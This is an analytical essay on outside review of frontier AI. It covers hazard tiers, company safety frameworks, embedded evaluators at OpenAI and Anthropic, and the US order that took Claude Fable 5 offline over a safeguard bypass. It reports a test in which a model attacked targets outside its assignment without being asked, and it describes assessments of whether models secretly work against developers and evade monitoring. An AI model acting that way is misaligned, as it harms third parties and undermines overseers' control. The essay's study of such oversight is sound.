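| What follows if the company launches anyway | It has broken the law | The auditors' report goes to the board, and perhaps to a regulator | Possibly penalties, if it ignored a warning and harm resulted |

Under a deployment licence, the nine successes would probably delay the launch until the developer had repaired the safeguards. The licensing authority could also approve a narrower release, such as one limited to security firms whose identity the developer had checked. If the government had chosen a supervisory authority instead, the developer could launch on schedule and argue afterwards that one success in 20 was the right figure.

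An AAL-1 audit would fit into the eight weeks and would quite likely reveal the danger, because auditors can switch off the safety filters and the ability shows up in ordinary tests. An AAL-2 audit would take longer than the company wants to wait, but it would establish more about how the company reached its figure of one in 20 and whether it tested only requests the model was known to refuse. If the company followed its own release procedure, though, the auditors could truthfully confirm this and criticise the safeguards in the same report, and the company would then decide what to do.

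Under the hazard scale, the examiners would have seen the 14 successes months earlier. The model's level would not depend on the company's safety framework, so a lenient framework would not help the company. The examiners could also ask how well the company protected the model from theft while its engineers were using it, which a review just before public release might miss. If the company refused to improve its safeguards, the eventual law would determine whether the examiners could do more than complain.

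The outcome changes if the model's ability is harder to find, for example if it can take over the network only after specialists have spent a month building tools around it. A licensing authority that relied on a three-week test would approve the launch, making the model look safer than it is. AAL-2 auditors or resident examiners would have a better chance of finding the problem. Making the developer wait for a licence helps only if the decision is based on good evidence.

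### Objections to common levels

Any scale based on capability needs tests that people trust. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposal for federal legislation, Khan (2026) objects that there are no agreed methods for evaluating cyber capabilities, weapons capabilities or loss of control. The objection applies at least as strongly to the November framework, which would set levels for the same three dangers in six months. The EU's drafters took about nine months to finish their code, even though they let each developer define the tiers.

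Supporters of a hazard scale could start with a few broad levels and revise them as tests improved. Checking the levels against real incidents, as the framework proposes, would help with cyberattacks, because attacks involving AI have already happened. It would help much less with biological weapons, because regulators hope there will never be an incident to learn from. The framework responds to doubts about whether the government can do this by arguing that the country has managed hard things before and needs the courage to do so again. Those precedents are encouraging, but they don't show how to test for loss of control.

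Waiting for perfect tests also has a drawback, because companies set their own standards in the meantime. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises over the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. In a September 2026 letter to the US Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. If the claim about the developers is right, an audit that only checks whether a company follows its own policy is a weak safeguard, since the company can change the policy. Brundage and colleagues partly avoid this problem by having auditors also apply regulations and industry best practice, but best practice comes largely from the same few companies.

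Proposals differ on who should do the checking. Brundage and colleagues prefer an industry of private auditors, partly because they do not want to rely entirely on governments to have enough expertise and move fast enough. The November framework gives the job to federal employees. Private auditors can probably hire specialists more quickly, but they also need customers. Rif Saurous of METR, one of the research groups that examined OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the companies will keep working with them. As a remedy, a panel of experts that advised California's governor suggested that the state could assign evaluations to auditors instead of letting companies hire them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous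 OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), which also quotes Saurous.

Assignment would remove the fear of losing a customer, and it would work at any assurance level. Federal examiners would not have that fear, but an examiner who spends years in one company's offices may grow close to its staff or hope to work there. The November framework has no rotation or cooling-off period to prevent this.

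## Outside review in AI companies' own safety frameworks

While governments debate common hazard levels, AI companies sort their models by danger in their own safety frameworks. Each framework also states when the company consults outsiders and what it does with their findings. The companies mostly make these decisions themselves, although in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some outside evaluators work in their offices.

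### The promise made in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a safety framework and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". It also promised to explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments, academics and the public took part in assessing its models' risks, judging its framework and checking whether it followed that framework.

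The words "if at all" turn this commitment into a duty to disclose, which a company that consulted nobody could meet by saying so. The second draft of the EU code, published seven months later, contained almost the same rule, so on this point it added little to what the companies that signed in Seoul had already promised.

### Three companies' rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two risk tiers, High and Critical. Broadly, a model in the High tier could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, while one in the Critical tier could open up new routes. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development as well, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

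The people who apply these rules all belong to OpenAI. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of the company's leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior management can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

Under the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI works with outside testers if it decides that a release warrants this and suitable testers are available. It may also seek outsiders to attack its safeguards, particularly when a model has passed the High threshold. This is the closest the framework comes to linking outside testing to a tier. OpenAI's advisory group may also ask independent experts for their opinion of the evidence.

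In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy around Risk Reports, in which it describes the dangers of its models and justifies its safeguards. The policy requires outside review of these reports only in certain circumstances, and Anthropic appoints the reviewers.

Anthropic has also invited pilot reviews, some of them fairly thorough. METR (2025) reviewed a pilot risk report using internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work, and judged whether Anthropic had good reasons for what it removed from the public version.

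METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) went less far. It covers part of an Anthropic Risk Report that relies heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR saw some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but did not assess whether the company was right to leave it out of the report.

Even a thorough review affects a launch only if Anthropic acts on it. The February rewrite also weakened an earlier promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). So a reviewer who finds the safeguards inadequate can no longer hold the company to an unconditional promise to pause.

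Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under the 2025 versions, the company may use outside evaluators when it needs their expertise to judge how close a model is to one of these levels. If a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety, Google DeepMind aims to inform the relevant government authorities. "Where appropriate", it may give them test results and its plans for safeguards. Government notice therefore depends partly on the model's capability level, but the framework gives the authorities no power to stop a release.

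In all three cases the company decides whether the trigger has occurred, picks the reviewer and makes the final decision. None of the frameworks gives an outsider the kind of power the US government used when it ordered Claude Fable 5 offline.

### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria to test how much these documents commit the companies to do. They adapted the criteria from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and grouped them under identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process. For each company on each criterion, they recorded a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

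Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a lack of known methods can't fully explain the low scores.

The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices together would have scored 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also 0%. These scores measure a company's internal checks, not how well it uses outside reviewers. But a company can more easily ignore an outside warning when it has no auditor or risk officer whose job is to follow it up.

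Stelling and colleagues also criticised the frameworks' wording. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and often left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. For example, if a company has written that it "may consider" a delay when an outside tester finds that a model's safeguards fail, it can launch the model the day after such a finding without breaking its commitment.

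The study is limited evidence of how companies behave because it scored written commitments, so a company with careful staff but a vague document would score badly. Anthropic's score also predates the February 2026 rewrite of its framework. Still, outsiders can't hold a company to its promises without knowing what they are, and the low scores are informative on that point.

### GPT-6 Astra in the Critical tier

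On 7 August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model would reach Critical, the company's top tier. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI placed Astra in the Critical tier for cyber capabilities, the first of its models to reach that tier.

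OpenAI began a staged release two days later. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were due to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI planned to give the full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

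The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of the simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment through software they depended on, without being asked to. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. These figures come from The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

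The institute reported its results on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began. The results describe the model without its filters, so they do not show that the public version was dangerous, though they suggest how much OpenAI was relying on the filters.

In an account of its external testing, OpenAI dates its support for such independent evaluations of early versions to the launch of GPT-4, in March 2023. It published its first Preparedness Framework that December, according to a progress report by OpenAI (2025) on its summit commitments, so outside testing began before the company had risk tiers. The testing was also already broad before any model reached the Critical tier. For GPT-5, outside groups examined skills including working alone for long periods, deceiving people, planning laboratory experiments and hacking.

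The Critical rating clearly came with stronger safeguards and tighter limits on who could use Astra's full abilities. Customers needed OpenAI's permission to use the strongest cyber tools. There is little sign that the rating gave outsiders a larger part in the decision to release the model, and OpenAI's own framework did not require anyone else's approval.

### The September pledges

The biggest change in outsiders' access followed a series of safety incidents in the summer, when AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, broke into other organisations' systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have prevented such incidents, because they arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures,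 such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. An evaluator who sees only the finished model cannot check this.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would follow and spoke of "employee-like access". Neither promise depended on a model reaching a particular tier.

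Ten days later OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives the company time to fix what assessors find before the assessors publish it. This delay is sensible for a flaw that an attacker could exploit the same day, but harder to justify for a finding about poor management, where it would mainly spare the company embarrassment.

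### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged documents and the model's architecture remain off limits.

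Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. The terms seem to have improved during the negotiations, since Reuters had reported earlier the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared exposing trade secrets.

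Anthropic is developing three levels of access for its evaluators. At the first, they carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. At the third, they also get employee-like access. METR is the evaluator at this level.

These levels do not depend on how dangerous the model is or how severe the risk is. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. It has only first-level access, so it needs permission to publish, even though the chapter covers one of the gravest risks. A careless report on biological weapons could itself be dangerous, but redactions would be enough to withhold hazardous details, and Anthropic already has a procedure for them at the higher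 levels. The company has agreed to consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

### The October dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood Research team that investigated the summer's most serious incident, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

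The researchers believe that OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders. Korbak wrote that the company told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.

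OpenAI gives a different account. It said the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", in a statement quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company told the *Wall Street Journal* that an investigation had confirmed the violations, that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reproduces this statement but reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers.

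The public evidence does not settle the dispute. OpenAI has not described what the three shared, so outsiders cannot check its accusation, but an employer can have good legal reasons not to publish such details. An employee whose job included talking to METR may also have gone further than company policy allowed, particularly if the limits were unclear.

The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, urging it to keep working with outside researchers and to protect open discussion between those researchers and OpenAI's staff. OpenAI agreed with their recommendations and denied that it was retreating from its promise about evaluators. The dismissals could still harm outside review, because evaluators depend on employees to tell them which records to look at, and employees who fear for their jobs will probably tell them less.

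### OpenAI's first embedded assessments

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave, and Goodfire develops tools for looking at what happens inside them. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it had signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

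The terms differ widely from one assessor to the next, and OpenAI's are narrower than those METR has at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Six people, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No approval needed; narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly |
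| METR at OpenAI | Harmful or unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Intermediate versions of the model and records from that run | After OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether monitoring would reveal it | Six people for four months; agreed models, periods and questions | Two reports; OpenAI may redact evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
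| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally | Its own report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", which the announcement does not define | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

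The programme has several strengths. METR can set its own priorities within the training run, so it can look for problems that OpenAI has not thought of. Apollo can examine training data and intermediate versions of a model, which evaluators rarely see. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their controls, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. An outsider who sees only a finished model can say little about the first or third claim.

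But this is not the access Altman promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

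The limits on conversations with employees may matter most. Apollo's assessors can talk freely only to employees on an approved list. They can ask to speak to others, but if an employee who isn't on the list approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They also cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

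Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo assessor that someone turned off a monitoring tool for a weekend in August. If August falls within the agreed period, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds. Otherwise, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. OpenAI can decline, in which case Apollo may report the refusal and that it limited the conclusions. The public would then know that some information was missing, but not that the monitoring tool had been off.

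In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls this right to explain its limits an essential part of the agreement. The right protects readers from mistaking a restricted investigation for a complete one, but it gives them no way to judge how serious the missing facts are.

OpenAI can also refuse to give Apollo information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. These reasons are legitimate but broad, and OpenAI decides whether they apply. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) points out that redacting the supporting evidence could make it hard for other researchers to check how Apollo reached its conclusions.

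Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish anything about it. Apollo argued for embedding evaluators because some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, so this restriction withholds findings from the public in an area where outside scrutiny is most needed. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full findings. It is independent of OpenAI's management but is part of the organisation under review.

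Some of these restrictions protect OpenAI from theft and would be prudent with any visitor. Allowing assessors to speak only to a list of approved employees is harder to defend on those grounds, since speaking to an unlisted engineer does not make an assessor who has passed a security check more likely to steal a model.

As thezvi observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, so the programme does not include an audit. OpenAI and Transluce plan a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions, but they have not yet settled the details.

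### Who pays and who chooses

An evaluator can work inside a company for months and still depend on its goodwill. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, only computing power, equipment and a place to work. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but OpenAI still approves Transluce's staff and decides on its requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often.

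Goodfire looks less independent. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should probably treat it as technical help, not as a check on the company.

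Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further and argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors examine. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. METR has better terms at Anthropic, but Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, so the problem of independence remains.

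Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, has heard evaluators describe the same pressure to stay on good terms with companies that Saurous of METR described, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Even an unpaid laboratory faces this pressure, because it needs access to do its research. The pressure may be stronger for the few groups that work with several developers, because a reputation for harsh reports could lose them invitations from more than one.

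Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the situation to the bond market before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could effectively shop for a favourable rating. She suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. More than 200 researchers and evaluators also proposed in an open letter that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest, and that companies give several groups the same access as their own safety staff.

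A common fund would weaken the financial tie, but a company could still refuse to readmit a group that had criticised it. Giving several groups equal access would help more with that, because excluding one critic would achieve little if the others could report the same facts.

More money could also pay for more people. When METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI in the summer, the team had three researchers. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

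## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce used export-control law to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) describes this as apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

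### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was the public version. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that a user who got past them would be less likely to reach anything dangerous.

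According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to break these safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Anthropic warned at launch that no safeguard was perfect and that someone would probably find one eventually.

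Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that his company's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon was responding to a government request for feedback, according to a source cited in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays Politico's reporting.

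Accounts of the next day differ. According to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and one called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". But a person close to Anthropic said that the White House first contacted the chief executive, Dario Amodei, around noon on Friday. Amodei then had three calls with senior officials, including the Treasury and Commerce secretaries, and argued that they had misunderstood the problem. The order arrived at 5:21 pm, so by this account Anthropic had little more than five hours to respond.

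A source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company suddenly got 90 minutes to remove the model and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* attributes this to reporting by Fortune.

### The dispute over the danger

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a bypass that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or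 withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the same method, according to a Semafor report cited by Financial Express. It is unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised this in their conversations, and that it blocks access from inside China.

Anthropic described the bypass as narrow. It had seen the technique expose only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which it said other public models could find without any bypass. It also warned that applying this standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

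On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added to the first statement by disclosing that, in one case, Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also find all the vulnerabilities in the report.

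Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the available outside opinion mostly supports it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, appears to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report. She concluded that its findings "should never have triggered an export control", quoted by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. In an open letter, more than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated, though if Moussouris is right about who had read the report, they had not read it themselves.

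thezvi accepts Moussouris's assessment but still thinks that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when the government asked. That seems right. A voluntary pause of a few days would have let both sides examine the report, and would probably have cost customers less than the order did.

Whether Anthropic's warning about a halt to releases was correct depends on which standard the government was applying. Every safeguard in use has some weakness, so a rule against any bypass would stop new releases, but a rule against only those bypasses that give attackers something they can't get elsewhere would not. According to a Wired report relayed by Park (2026) in *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No*, the White House demanded that Anthropic block all jailbreaks before Fable 5 could return. Security experts considered this impossible, and the government later lifted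 the controls without such a guarantee.

### Export law and access to a chatbot

The order was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, can use such a letter to tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. In his letter, Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for violations.

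The letter cited two provisions, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, lets the government require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

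The second provision fits the order poorly because the order covered foreigners from every country. For example, a Canadian lawyer in Toronto needed permission on the same terms as an intelligence officer in Beijing.

It is also doubtful that using a chatbot counts as an export. A user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's parameters stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau did not treat remote use of software as an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

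The government could reply that access lets outsiders copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but under the regulations, showing that version to a foreigner in the United States isn't an export.

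The case is stronger for Anthropic's own foreign employees, because some of them work directly with the parameters. Rozenshtein also considers it arguable that some of a model's answers, such as instructions that help someone carry out a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible on 15 June, before the letter was public. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", as quoted by Gizmodo. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which probably made a ruling on Commerce's powers less likely.

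### The conditions of return

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, later led the negotiations while Amodei kept a lower profile. According to Fortune (2026), US officials promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with their security concerns. They lifted the restrictions in two stages.

| Letter | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Terms |
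|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for any foreign national | Licence needed for any foreign national | Anthropic may apply for a licence |
| 26 June | No change | No licence needed for listed organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own | Anthropic will work with the government on standards and releases; Lutnick may change the list at any time |
| 30 June | Controls withdrawn | Controls withdrawn | Anthropic will address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future models, and report malicious activity; Commerce may reimpose the controls |

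Users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations and kept coordinating with the government on access for other partners.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 harder to use for defence.

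In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. An executive order on federal review, signed ten days before the shutdown, had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, yet Fable 5 was subject to something very close to it for 18 days.

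Anthropic also promised to give designated government partners expanded early access to any future model that "materially" advances capabilities relevant to national security. This ties outside testing to what a model can do, as many proposals for tiered rules recommend, but the published commitment does not specify who decides whether a model qualifies.

### Was the order proportionate?

The EU's legal test of proportionality doesn't bind the US government, but its three questions help to separate the parts of the dispute.

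The order had to suit its aim, but the letter did not state what that aim was. The regulation it cited suggests that the government wanted to keep advanced hacking skills away from foreign military intelligence. Cutting off access would serve that aim if the bypass unlocked such skills. It would do little if the bypass unlocked only what GPT-5.5 already offered, because foreign spies could switch to that model within minutes.

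Nationality was also a crude way to define who was dangerous. As written, the order restricted Anthropic's foreign researchers but not American criminals, who lost access only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. Rozenshtein noted that such a control might exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem. It is even harder to see why the order covered Mythos 5. The reported problem was in Fable 5's safeguards, whereas Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to selected partners. The government has not publicly explained why it included Mythos 5.

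The order looks weakest on necessity, because Commerce could have tried several lighter measures. It could have set a deadline for repairs, demanded a temporary block on nearly all computer-security requests, or limited Fable 5 to customers whose identity Anthropic had checked. A better classifier was central to the eventual fix, and Anthropic could perhaps have built it while Fable 5 stayed online.

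The government says it did try a lighter measure. If Sacks is right, Anthropic could have repaired the model and chose not to. But a company can't realistically train and test a new classifier in 90 minutes, so the offer was useful only if officials were willing to wait. The voluntary withdrawal they sought would also have been no lighter for customers than the order.

In a letter on 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick when the government first raised its concerns and whether it gave Anthropic the facts and a chance to respond (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Public accounts do not settle either point, or how long the new classifier took to build. An 18-day shutdown is hard to defend if that work took two days, but officials had a better reason not to leave the gap open if it took two weeks.

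The last question is whether the burden was excessive for the risk. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Businesses that had built it into their products lost it without notice, and security teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. This disruption would be minor compared with a successful attack on a power grid, but far too great if the order only blocked something that a free chatbot could do.

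The public evidence points towards the second case, but it has gaps. Anthropic ran the comparison with other models itself. Moussouris read Amazon's report but may not have seen any intelligence the government held about China. If a hostile group was using the bypass and getting more from it than other models offered, the shutdown would be much easier to justify.

### The missing rules

Anthropic and its competitors had no published threshold for which findings would justify taking a model offline. The House members asked whether Commerce had tested all comparable models against the same standard. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. Anthropic was already in a bitter legal fight with the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that the motive was political, but with a published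 threshold, outsiders could have checked whether the government was treating Anthropic like its competitors.

Commerce also had no graded set of responses to choose from. It had a licence requirement, which it softened only afterwards by adding exceptions. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it.

Anthropic has begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. As Anthropic describes the proposal, a jailbreak would score higher in four circumstances:

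- It gives users abilities well beyond those of existing tools.
- It works for many kinds of attack.
- An attacker needs little effort to turn it into a working attack.
- Other people can easily find or obtain it.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two, whatever its score on the others. With such a scale, both sides could have argued about something more precise than whether a "jailbreak" had occurred. However, the scale would not limit the government, and the companies drafting it sell the models it would be used to judge.

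The order also came without written reasons or a defined route of appeal. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence, but the House members still had to ask what the criteria were and who would decide. The 30 June letter did not fill these gaps. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), it sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and promises no notice, hearing or appeal. An emergency may justify acting before the paperwork is ready, but it does not justify going 18 days without giving reasons. The government could have shared any secret reasons with people who had security clearance.

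Members of Congress have since proposed a more explicit power. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. The bill would let the federal cybersecurity agency order developers to install the means to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, according to CyberScoop. Throttling would at least be a step short of a shutdown.

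### Testing without an agreed decision-maker

Fable 5 had more outside testing than many models get, but it was still recalled. Anthropic considered the absence of a universal jailbreak sufficient for launch. The government had helped test the safeguards but had not agreed to that or any other standard, and three days after the launch it acted on a finding much narrower than a universal jailbreak.

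The Commerce Department has its own AI testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, the centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's specialists thought highly of the safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate in its order. Anthropic does not say when the centre reached this assessment, so Lutnick may not have had it on 12 June.

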